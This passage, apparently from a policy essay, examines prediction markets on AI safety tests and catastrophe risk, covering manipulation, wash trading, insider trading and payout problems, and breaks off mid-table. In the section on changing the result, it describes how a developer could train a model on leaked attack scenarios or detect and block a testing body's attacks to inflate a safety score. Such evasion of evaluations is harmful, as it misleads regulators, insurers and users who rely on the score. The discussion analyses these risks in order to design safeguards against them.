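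Betting could even make some claims vaguer. If critics challenge only statements precise enough to bet on, a cautious developer will avoid claims like "our model resists at least 95% of attacks" in favor of ones like "safety is our highest priority", which can't lose a bet. Cowen raised a related worry, that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan replied on Econlib that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That reply works for scholars arguing among themselves, where someone will usually demand a definition, but a company's press office can ignore the demand.

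### Paying people to be accurate

The best evidence that stakes change what people say comes from surveys about politics. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation fell under Ronald Reagan. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested whether partisans believe those answers. In one experiment, each correct answer improved some respondents' chances of winning a gift card in a raffle, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. In another, the researchers paid respondents for correct answers and paid them a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%. The second result suggests that some of the partisan answers were guesses. Tabarrok took an early version of the study as evidence for betting in *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans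 Pay* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found a similar effect, but they added a comparison that makes the effect look like weaker support for markets. They asked national samples about unemployment, the federal debt and other economic facts in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Some respondents earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer. The researchers measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in favor of the respondent's party, minus the share that were wrong in the other direction. Without payment, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points.

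In the 2008 survey, asking people to be accurate reduced bias about as much as paying them $2 an answer. One group got no money, only a message in red type saying that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who got neither. Among people who knew little about politics, neither the message nor the money made a difference, presumably because they had no better answer to give.

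Both methods worked less well on politically charged questions. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the question, the effect of payment and appeals fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from chance, although the drop could also have been due to chance. A contract that names a well-known company or a president's AI policy might bring out the same loyalties.

These experiments show that people sometimes give less accurate answers than they could, and that a small reward can improve those answers. But the respondents were answering a researcher in private, about facts already on record. A chief executive who calls a model safe is speaking to customers and investors, and may gain millions of dollars if they believe it. A possible loss of a few thousand dollars in a prediction market would hardly affect that incentive. Damage to the executive's reputation might,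 but only if those customers and investors followed the market.

Hanson's proposal has also been tested directly in science. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reports that a conversation about his paper between Anna Dreber and Thomas Pfeiffer led to markets on whether psychology findings would replicate. But those markets did not test whether psychologists make more careful claims when they expect such a market.

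### What happened when people did bet on AI

Few public bets on AI have run long enough to show whether losers change what they say. In the clearest case, ChatGPT had earned a D on one of Caplan's economics exams, and in January 2023 he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would earn A's on five of six such exams by January 2029. Within three months, the newer model GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, and it later earned another on a new one. Caplan publicly abandoned his skepticism about what AI could do. The exam result, rather than the $500, probably changed his mind, since he graded the exam himself. But in 2026 he still scoffed at the idea that AI could cause extinction.

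A bet by the blogger Scott Alexander shows the value of fixed, written terms. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an AI would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as one with a raven holding a key in its mouth. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. But the image generator he used did not produce images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. After readers objected, he withdrew the claim, which might have stood without written terms. He announced a win again in 2025, using a better model.

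A famous person seems to lose very little by refusing a bet. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, offered to bet $1 million against it. Musk did not accept and kept making similar predictions. A standing market would have let Marcus bet without Musk's consent, which is its main advantage over a personal challenge, but Musk would still have had nothing at stake.

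Caplan's two extinction bets stay open until 2030, and neither side has shown any sign of changing its mind. Caplan says AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so a pessimist should now be even more confident of winning. He thinks his own side of the bet is better than before, because he will double his money in under four years instead of twelve.

### People who only see the price

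Most of the public would never trade in a market on AI risk. Earlier proposals for markets on climate change raised the question of whether the price would change such people's minds. In 2014 the law professor Michael Vandenbergh and colleagues proposed a climate prediction market, one of several proposals to use bets on future temperatures to help settle whether global warming is a serious problem. In *Betting on Climate Policy*, Lucas and Mormann (2019) went further and asked governments to sponsor markets on which policies would work. In one example, a contract pays $1 for every 100 million metric tons of carbon that American transport emits in 2030, so a price of $20 is a forecast of 2 billion tons. One version applies only if the government funds research on more efficient engines, and another only if it doesn't. The difference between the two prices is the forecast effect of the research.

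Lucas and Mormann observe that arguments about climate policy often depend on predictions rather than values, and that each side can dismiss the other's predictions as biased or corrupt. They hope that a market price would be harder to dismiss, especially for conservatives who trust markets. The same hope applies to AI risk, where arguments also often depend on predictions that each side can dismiss. But Lucas and Mormann also say that voters know little about policy because a single vote rarely decides anything and thinking carefully takes effort. A voter who won't read a report on carbon taxes has no more reason to look up the price of a carbon contract, and one who does see the price may misread it.

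In 2023 Moran Cerf, Sandra Matz and Malcolm MacIver published two field studies in which people bet on climate events. Betting changed participants' concern about climate change, their support for action against it and their knowledge of the subject. The change depended on how well people did in their bets in only one of the studies. Someone with a bet on next month's temperature has a reason to follow the news about it, which may be why the bettors learned something. People who only saw the odds would lack that reason. Greater concern also doesn't mean greater accuracy, and traders in a market on AI tests might become less worried if the models kept passing.

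To learn whether market prices affect how much the public believes safety claims, a government could show randomly chosen people a company's claim, with or without the market price beside it, and ask how much they believe it. Learning whether markets change what developers say would take longer. The government could open contracts on a randomly chosen half of the models it planned to test, then compare developers' statements about those models with their statements about the rest.

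## Manipulation and inside information

If a market price affected how much people trusted an AI model, the model's developer would have a reason to spend money to raise it. Other people could profit by tampering with the test or by trading on results that the public hasn't seen. The evidence on these dangers comes from theory, laboratory experiments, play-money markets and commercial exchanges.

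### Buying a better price

Raising a price costs more in a market with a larger subsidy. If the market maker's liquidity parameter, b, is $100,000, Model M's developer has to buy about 179,200 "yes" contracts for $138,600 to raise the model's price from 60% to 90%. If 60% is the right probability, those contracts are worth $107,500 on average, so the developer should expect to lose about $31,100. That loss is small compared with a large developer's publicity budget. If the model passes, the developer makes a profit of $40,500.

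A trader who buys "no" contracts until the price is back at 60% puts up $40,500 and can expect to gain the $31,100 that the developer loses. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) generalizes this argument. In its model, the other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they correct for what they expect on average, so the average push has no effect. The part they can't predict gives informed traders more mistakes to profit from, so they have reason to trade more, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson calls prediction market prices "especially incorruptible" and welcomes rich manipulators to markets on climate change.

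The argument looks sound for a large push on Model M's price. The $31,100 available is more than the $19,300 that the security researcher expected to earn by moving the price from 50% to 80%. But raising the price from 60% to 65% costs the developer only about $540 on average, which is too little to attract an informed opponent.

Opponents also have to recognize an attempt to manipulate the price. The developer has run its own attack tests, so its purchases might mean that those tests went well. When the price jumps to 90%, $40,500 is a lot for a trader to stake on a guess that the buyer is bluffing. Traders are more likely to mistake manipulation for informed trading if developers often trade honestly on what they know.

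### Experiments with pushed prices

Laboratory results conflict on whether manipulation works. In an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006, some traders had a reason to want a high price. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast from the price. Those traders tried to manipulate the price, but the observers' forecasts got no worse. However, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that manipulators with ample funds, which an AI developer would have, could mislead people who relied on the price.

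The best field evidence is from Manifold, the play-money site. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 of its markets into three groups. They raised the price by 5 points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another and left the rest alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Many of the questions were about AI. The average market had 27 traders when the experiment began, probably more than a contract on an obscure attack test would attract at first.

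The pushes lasted because traders treat a price as evidence. Someone who thought the chance was 55% and sees a price of 65% may conclude that others know something, and settle on 60%. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, this learning makes a push harder to undo, and the results across markets are consistent with that. When the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, giving traders a second estimate, 47% of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in other markets. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests an easy precaution. A government could publish an AI forecaster's estimate beside each price so that traders have something to compare it with.

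Markets with more traders also recovered faster, with prices reversing 33% of the push within a week in markets above the median number of traders and 17% in those below it. When Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, with pushes of 4 points that cost an average of $15.72. Prices again moved partway back over six days, perhaps slightly faster than before, but the sample was too small to be sure.

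In older experiments, markets recovered much faster. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer reported placing large bets at racetracks, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But he canceled the bets after about 12 minutes, and racing fans have a shared sense of what a horse's odds should be. Nobody has a similar sense of the odds for an attack test that has never been run.

None of this shows that a push of 30 points would last. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes are less convincing. They also expect a push of a given size to last longer in a market with much more money, because undoing it costs more, but they haven't tested either idea. A developer that only wants a good number for the week it launches a model might not need a lasting push, since a price that takes a month to recover would cover that week.

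Suspicion of manipulation can make a market less useful even if nobody manipulates it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played managers who could base decisions on a market price. When there were manipulators in the market, the managers underused the information in the price. When they only suspected manipulation, they still trusted the price less and chose worse policies. Officials would probably always have some suspicion, because everyone knows which way an AI developer would want to push the price in a market on its own model. To be useful, the price has to be hard to manipulate, and officials have to believe that it is.

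### Fake trading

A developer that has pushed up a price would want it to look as if many traders agree. Traders can create that impression through wash trading, which means buying and selling among themselves to add to the recorded volume without taking any risk. Wash trading is illegal on American exchanges.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looks for fake trades in Polymarket's complete trading records. Its method flags accounts that keep closing their positions and trade mainly with other accounts that do the same. By this measure, nearly 25% of all trading since November 2022 was probably fake. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% that October. Over the whole period, it was 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets. One group of 200 accounts traded more than 116 million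 contracts, almost entirely with each other, and lost a total of $57.86.

These are estimates, since nobody can prove what the account holders intended. Sirolly and colleagues don't accuse them of trying to influence forecasts. More likely, they hoped to qualify for a giveaway of cryptocurrency to active users. Polymarket made this activity easy by charging no fees and not verifying users' identities.

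Hanson's market maker would make wash trading even easier, because a trader wouldn't need an accomplice. The program charges the change in its cost function, so a trader who buys 10,000 contracts and immediately sells them back recovers all the money. Without a fee, that trader could generate any amount of volume for free. With a fee of 1 cent a contract, a million contracts of fake trading would cost $10,000. A better defense is for the operator to publish the number of verified people who hold a contract and how much they stand to lose, instead of the volume, and never to tie rewards to volume.

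### Changing the result

A trader who can decide the outcome doesn't have to forecast it. Someone who buys *N* contracts at price *p* and then makes the event happen gains

*N* × (1 − *p*)

If contracts pay $1 each, a trader who buys 10,000 contracts on Model M failing at 38 cents each spends $3,800 and makes a profit of $6,200 if they can make the model fail. Unlikely events are the most tempting to cause because their contracts cost the least. Ten thousand contracts on a serious AI incident at 3 cents each cost only $300, and a trader who caused the incident would make a profit of $9,700.

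With an automated market maker, the price rises as the person buys, which puts a ceiling on the profit even without a position limit. If b is $100,000, the most that someone who controls the outcome can take from the sponsor is:

| Contract | Opening price | No limit | Limit of 10,000 contracts | Limit of 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M fails its test | 38 cents | $96,800 | $6,100 | $620 |
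| A serious incident happens | 3 cents | $350,700 | $9,700 | $970 |

A limit on contracts works better here than a limit on money spent, because a trader with a $5,000 limit could buy almost 100,000 of the contracts that open at 3 cents.

These sums would matter little to the developer. A good safety score may win it customers worth far more, so it has a reason to train its model specifically to score well on the test even if nobody bets on the result. The market mostly adds a temptation for people who otherwise wouldn't care about the score, such as graders, contractors who write the scenarios, and the auditor's staff.

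The draft contract could be manipulated in several ways. If Model M resists 1,898 of the 2,000 attacks, it scores 94.9% and fails, but changing two verdicts would raise its score to 95% and make it pass. Two graders judge every record and a third settles disagreements, so changing a verdict would take two dishonest graders. The cancellation clause is easier to exploit. It returns everyone's money if the attacks leak, so a trader who expects to lose could leak them on purpose. If a second auditor kept spare scenarios, the test could go ahead anyway. The developer could also interfere by watching its own traffic. It doesn't know which accounts belong to the testing body, but 2,000 unusual requests over two weeks might stand out, and it could then quietly block the remaining attacks. Running all the attacks within a few hours would leave it less time to detect and block them.

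*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market in which every trader can influence the result. The traders are employees betting on whether a project will finish on time. Each works to speed up or delay the project, depending on how they bet, and works harder the further their own estimate is from the price. Suppose two traders are equally risk-averse and the price is 80%. If the optimist believes 90%, the pessimist must believe about 64% for the market to balance. The gaps are 10 and 16 points, so the pessimist works harder and the project becomes less likely to finish on time. At prices below 50%, the optimist works harder. Their efforts cancel exactly only at 50%, and much of the effort is wasted at any price.

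If the same were true of AI tests, betting would do the most harm to the models that looked safest. But Ottaviani and Sørensen's work is only theoretical, and they left it to others to measure the size of the effect. Their theoretical model also treats all effort alike. A safety engineer who bets that Model M will pass could then fix its weaknesses, which is what the government wants, or train it on leaked scenarios, which raises its score without making it safer.

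*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) points out that the people who can influence an outcome are often the best informed about it, such as a congressional staffer who knows how a vote is likely to go. With AI tests, these people are the developer's engineers and the testing body's staff. Barring everyone who could change the result from trading would therefore also remove much of the information the market was supposed to collect.

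Manipulation can also harm people outside the market. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies contracts that settle on the price of another asset, where a trader can profit by distorting that price. Ordinary traders lose money to the manipulator, and the asset's price becomes less informative. Shading the result of an attack test would do similar damage, because hospitals, insurers and regulators that never looked at the market would be relying on a false score.

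A sponsor can in principle write payment rules that never reward anyone for causing harm, but Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) show in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that this is expensive. With *n* forecasters, the sponsor may have to pay roughly *n* times as much as under ordinary rules. If a forecaster can win up to $1,000 by correctly predicting that Model M will fail, the sponsor can remove the temptation to sabotage it by paying that forecaster a $1,000 bonus whenever it passes. Every forecaster needs the same bonus, so with 500 forecasters the sponsor pays $500,000 for each pass. A sponsor might be able to afford such bonuses for a panel of ten experts, but not for a market open to the public.

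### Trading on secrets

Insiders already bet on events at AI companies. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's report, adds that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, all on events at OpenAI. In the 40 hours before the company launched its web browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again. Unusual Whales judged the trades by signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet, so some of them may have been lucky guesses.

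The first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market came on April 23, 2026, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). The indictment accuses an Army master sergeant of making about $409,881 from 13 Polymarket trades based on classified knowledge of an operation in Venezuela. In May, authorities arrested a Google security engineer who they say made more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The closest parallel for a testing body is the reported case against a KPMG employee, which Tupikova (2026) describes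 in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*. KPMG, an accounting firm, examines other companies much as a testing body examines AI developers.

Insiders can trade on what they know even when almost no money is at stake, as happened on Manifold in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whose signers included the heads of the leading AI companies. Ten days before it came out, someone who knew about it opened a market on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders with no inside knowledge pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. Then several people who had seen the statement, or had heard about it from someone who had, began to buy.

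The Center privately asked for the market to be deleted, because an early leak could have spoiled the announcement. The creator sold out, changed his username and hid some comments, which only made other users more curious. Some insiders filled the comments with jokes so their buying would look like part of a prank. A few agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying at a low price. One of the site's best forecasters was almost certain that insiders were trading, but guessed that the statement would come later and lost a lot of play money. Shortly before publication, the price was still only 59%.

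Outsiders learned from this market that something was coming, so the secret partly leaked. But a group who knew the answer kept the price close to 50% for days because doing so benefited them. Money would have given them stronger reasons both to trade and to hide the answer.

### Whether insiders improve the forecast

Supporters of open trading say that the purpose of a prediction market is to use what insiders know. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests that markets could reveal what AI companies' staff know. If an engineer knew that Model M had a serious weakness and traded on it, the public would see a warning in the falling price without the engineer having to say anything. The post also acknowledges that some leaked information could be dangerous, and that people may behave worse if they expect leaks. A developer whose test results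 kept reaching the market might run fewer tests, or share the results with fewer staff.

Prices on large exchanges don't seem to depend mainly on insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and others of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of them, or 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer, but the study flagged only 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Insiders may matter more on narrow questions. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* also reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. Contracts on when a company will release a model have that form, and hundreds of employees may know the answer.

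*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, is more discouraging. Markets in which well-informed traders seemed to be taking advantage of the others had larger forecast errors. This may be because such trading is common on questions where news breaks suddenly, which are hard to forecast anyway. Markets with wide gaps between buying and selling prices had smaller errors, which the paper attributes to their attracting specialists rather than casual bettors. A security researcher who attacks Model M through an ordinary account is that kind of specialist and holds no confidential information.

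Insiders can also drive away traders who post offers to buy or sell. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model passes a test, its fair price is 62 cents, and a trader offers to sell at 64. The trader gains 2 cents on average from a buyer without inside knowledge, and loses 36 cents to one who knows that the model will pass. If more than about one buyer in 19 has inside knowledge, the trader loses money on average. Traders respond by raising their prices or leaving the market. An automated market maker keeps trading, so its sponsor covers the losses to insiders.

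Some leaks would help attackers. If a contract on whether Model M resists a particular kind of attack fell overnight from 90 cents to 40, anyone who wanted to misuse the model would know which attack to try, perhaps weeks before the developer had fixed the weakness. A contract on the overall pass rate would reveal much less, which is a good reason to avoid narrow contracts.

### Limits, names and bans

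Position limits protect best against a single rich trader. With b at $100,000, a limit of 10,000 contracts would let the developer raise the price from 60% to only about 62.4%, and it would need 18 accounts to reach 90%. But the same limit would stop the security researcher from raising the price above 52.5% when the evidence supports 80%, and would cut the researcher's expected profit from $19,300 to about $2,900. The operator also has to set the limit together with b, because if b were only $10,000, one account with 10,000 contracts could raise the price from 60% to 80%. A sensible compromise is a low limit for most traders and a higher one for those who can show they have no ties to the developer or the testing body.

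Limits are useless if one person can open 18 accounts, so the operator has to check identities. *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes that Polymarket's main exchange records every trade publicly but lets traders use pseudonyms, which makes it easy to trade on inside information. Kalshi checks names and has caught insiders. Fortune (2026) describes how Kalshi traced a run of almost perfect bets on videos by the YouTube star MrBeast to one of his editors, who had traded only about $4,000. Kalshi fined the editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him.

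Identity checks don't stop an insider from asking a friend to trade, and Sirolly and colleagues point out that collusion is hard to detect even on exchanges that know their customers. Small bets are the hardest to judge, because a few correct long shots could easily be luck. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named an unlikely choice as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Unlike Kalshi, a government operator could compare its list of traders with the staff lists of its own testing body.

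Hanson and Oprea assume in their model that traders allow for a manipulator's bias, and publishing who holds which contracts would help traders do so. If they can see that the developer owns most of the "yes" contracts, they have reason to trust a price of 90% less. But a critic who bet against a powerful company might not want it to know, and publishing the holdings of successful traders would encourage others to copy them. The operator could publish companies' holdings by name and individuals' holdings only as totals, such as the share of "yes" contracts held by the five largest accounts.

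Banning the testing body's staff, graders and auditors from trading is an easy decision. They could change the result, and what they know will be public within weeks. The ban should also cover the people who write the scenarios, because they know how hard the test is before trading closes.

Banning the developer and its staff is harder to justify, since they know things that the public may never learn. But prices in laboratory markets reflected less than half of traders' private information, and the insiders on Manifold hid their knowledge on purpose, so a ban would lose less information than it seems to. It would also make manipulation less convincing, because nobody would have to wonder whether a sudden price rise reflected a developer's own good results. Some companies are already adding prediction markets to their rules on staff trading. According to Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026),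 they list subjects that employees may not bet on or require permission for each trade. The operator could ask every developer whose models it lists to do the same. Investors, contractors and large customers would still be free to trade on what they heard, and no list of banned traders could include them all.

### Sealed results and a place to report

The longer a test score stays secret, the more tempting it is for insiders to trade on it. In the draft contract, the testing body runs its test in June and may publish as late as July 31, so its staff could know the score for almost two months. Closing the market before the test protects the contract on Model M, but staff could still trade related contracts, such as one on the developer's next model, or the developer's shares. The testing body should therefore score the records as fast as it can, keep the total from all but a few people, and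 release it to everyone at a time announced in advance. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the completed score sheet on the day the graders finish. If anyone changed a verdict afterward, the sheet would no longer match the fingerprint.

If an attack works on a model that millions of people use, the developer needs time to fix the weakness before the details are published. The testing body can publish the model's score immediately and withhold the successful attacks for, say, 90 days. During that time, people who know the details must not trade any contract that depends on them.

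Staff who know that a model is dangerous also need a confidential way to report it outside the market. With b at $10,000 and the price of a pass at 62%, an engineer who was sure that Model M would fail could make at most about $9,700 by betting against it, and would probably break an employment contract by doing so. The price would fall, but nobody would learn what was wrong with the model. If the engineer could tell the testing body in confidence, the government would learn about the flaw and could test for it or warn the developer. The government could offer a reward of about the same size, paid only after its own experts had confirmed the flaw and checked that the engineer hadn't put it there.

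With a confidential report, the public would learn of a problem later than it would from a falling market price, and an agency that disliked the news could ignore it. Publishing a summary of each confirmed report by a fixed deadline would partly address these problems. The market would still be useful because outsiders could bet on whether the flaws had been fixed.

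## Catastrophes the market cannot price

Prediction markets are worst at pricing the outcomes people fear most, such as AI causing human extinction or a plague that kills a billion people. A bet on one of these may take decades to settle, whereas a bet on whether a developer has fixed a flaw settles within months. By then, the winners may also be dead or unable to use the money.

### What a dollar is worth afterward

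Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens within a year. A buyer who pays *p* loses *p* if nothing happens and gains 1 − *p* if the catastrophe comes. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe that the buyer believes in, and *m* the worth of a dollar after the catastrophe relative to a dollar now. The buyer breaks even when

d × m × (1 − p) = (1 − d) × p

so the highest price the buyer will pay is

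p = dm ÷ (dm + 1 − d)

If *m* is 1, the price equals the probability, which is how people usually read a market price. If *d* is 10% and *m* is 0.2, because most shops and banks have closed, the price is about 2 cents. If *m* is zero, the price is zero.

Sellers make the same calculation, so the contract could trade at 2 cents even if every trader believed the chance was 10%. An official can't infer the probability from the price without knowing *m*. A price of 2.2 cents implies a 10% chance if *m* is 0.2, and a 31% chance if *m* is 0.05.

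Markets can price local disasters more easily than global ones. Kalshi and Polymarket already list contracts on hurricanes and earthquakes, as Pietruska describes in *Catastrophe markets*. A family that might lose its house in a storm may overpay for a contract because a dollar would be worth more to them after the storm than before. But people who live elsewhere can sell to that family until the price roughly matches the storm's probability. A global catastrophe would affect everyone, so there would be no outside sellers to correct the price.

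A contract that covers several kinds of disaster can be the most misleading. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a blog post, proposes putting $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 questions about AI. A reader objected that markets on a large fall in the world's population leave out its most likely cause. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a survivable pandemic that would trigger the payout, and a 7% chance that AI kills everyone. Buyers will pay only for the pandemic risk, because no one could collect if AI killed everyone. A contract that pays $1 would therefore trade at about 3 cents, even though the chance of the event is 10%.

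### Locking up money for ten years

Long contracts have the opposite error. Suppose a trader is certain that no AI catastrophe will happen in the next ten years. A "no" contract will then pay $1 in ten years, but 68 cents in a savings account at 4% will grow to the same amount. If the market pays no interest on stakes, the trader will pay at most 68 cents for "no", and a price of 32 cents for "yes" can persist even though this trader thinks it should be zero.

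Together, the two errors leave a wide range of prices that nobody has a reason to change. A trader who believes the chance is 10%, and who puts *m* at 0.2, won't pay more than 1.5 cents for "yes" or 66 cents for "no". That trader has no reason to buy either contract when the price of "yes" is between 1.5 and 34 cents.

Paying interest on stakes narrows the range of mispricing. If the operator pays the full 4%, the trader who is certain of survival will pay up to $1 for "no" and will expect to profit by buying it when "yes" trades at 32 cents. Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers whose winnings go to charity, invests the stakes but gives half of the growth to the foundation that runs it, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. If a government kept half of a 4% return, the certain trader would pay only 82 cents. Traders who expect stocks to return 7% a year would pay only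 about 75 cents even if they received the full 4%.

A state could afford to pay full interest by investing the stakes in its own bonds. But interest would not make up for money being worth less after a catastrophe. Even with full interest, traders who all believed the chance of catastrophe was 10% would push the price down to 2 cents and hold it there.

### Too few disasters to learn from

Nobody could check a market's price for an existential catastrophe against a record of past results. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a chapter on measuring existential risk, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that experiments can't verify predictions of apocalypse, "at least not more than once".

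Markets do little better at pricing rare disasters that people survive. If the true chance of one is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without any. Someone who forecast zero every year would then have a perfect record. The forum post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* describes this as a bigger problem than the difficulty of collecting winnings. People who overrate the danger lose money steadily, while people who underrate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. In most possible histories, money and influence therefore shift to traders who ignore the risk.

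Forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions may not help a government decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. After 38 of the short-term questions had settled, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported no significant correlation between accuracy on those questions and views on long-term risks, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

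### Loans, refuges and laws

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky avoids the payout problem by paying the pessimist first. Yudkowsky received $100 in 2017 and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface in 2030. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan calls it mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below 5.5% after inflation, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway. The method's weakness is that the terms amount to an interest rate, which depends on much besides fear of AI. A pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate should ignore the bet, since borrowers don't repay banks after the end of the world either.

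A larger bet with Greg Colburn (who signs his name Colbourn) had the same problem. In *I bet Greg Colburn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colburn supports. Colburn must repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. That is equivalent to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. When readers said he should have borrowed the money more cheaply, Colburn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger.

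The lender has to trust the borrower, too. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%. Other readers wanted a house or other property as security, but security can defeat the purpose of the bet, because a pessimist who has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the end than someone who never bet. A government that offered unsecured loans on these terms would also attract people who did not fear AI but needed credit.

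People stake far more when the winners can expect to enjoy the money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person has grown by at least 15% within a year. The odds imply a break-even chance of 20% for such growth, but that figure doesn't measure the danger from AI.

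Hanson's *Refuge Markets* proposes trading tickets to a shelter, because these would stay valuable until just before a catastrophe. The shelter, perhaps in a mine, would have years of food and power for about 80 residents who could restart society. Each ticket would reserve one of 30 places for amateurs during a set period. Each refuge would have a matching holiday resort with its own tickets. Some tickets would be valid only if a certain event happened, such as a break in relations between the United States and Russia. Refuge and resort ticket prices would both rise with the chance of that event, but refuge prices would also rise with the chance that disaster would follow it.

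Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes estimating the danger from the ratio of refuge ticket prices to resort ticket prices, since changes in interest rates and wealth should affect both. Suppose a resort ticket costs $2,000, a refuge stay is worth $500 as an unusual holiday, and buyers value a place during a disaster at $1 million. If the chance of disaster during the stay is 1 in 1,000, a refuge ticket is worth about $1,500, and the ratio is 0.75. If the chance doubles, the ratio rises to 1.25. But if buyers also come to believe that the guards will turn away half the ticket holders, the ratio falls back to 0.75 and no longer shows the increased danger. One of Hanson's readers predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets.

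Hanson admits that ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost of the refuges. A bigger problem for AI risk is that a refuge in a mine might protect people from a pandemic but probably not from a hostile AI that could reach them there. Tickets would be worthless in that disaster, so their price wouldn't reflect its probability.

Pessimists could also bet on the passage of laws that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centers, because the bets would pay out in the world where money is still useful. A pessimist who gives the moratorium a 20% chance of passing, and thinks that without it there is a 50% chance that money becomes worthless, should pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it passes. The extra 13 cents reflects the fear of catastrophe, but an observer who sees only the price can't tell how much of it comes from that fear and how much from a judgment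 about politics. Such bets also give whoever takes the other side of them a reason to lobby against the law.

### From a test score to a disaster

The remaining option is to use proxy outcomes, which are measurable events that stand in for one that nobody could settle a bet on. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* recommends events such as biotechnology accidents and conventional wars in which at least one side has nuclear weapons. These happen often enough that traders who underrate them also lose money. For AI, the obvious proxies are small incidents and the pass rates in the draft contract.

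In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how informative such questions are about extinction. They asked eight superforecasters how far each answer would move their estimate of the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. A score of 100% would mean that an answer was as informative as learning whether extinction will happen.

| Question | Average score |
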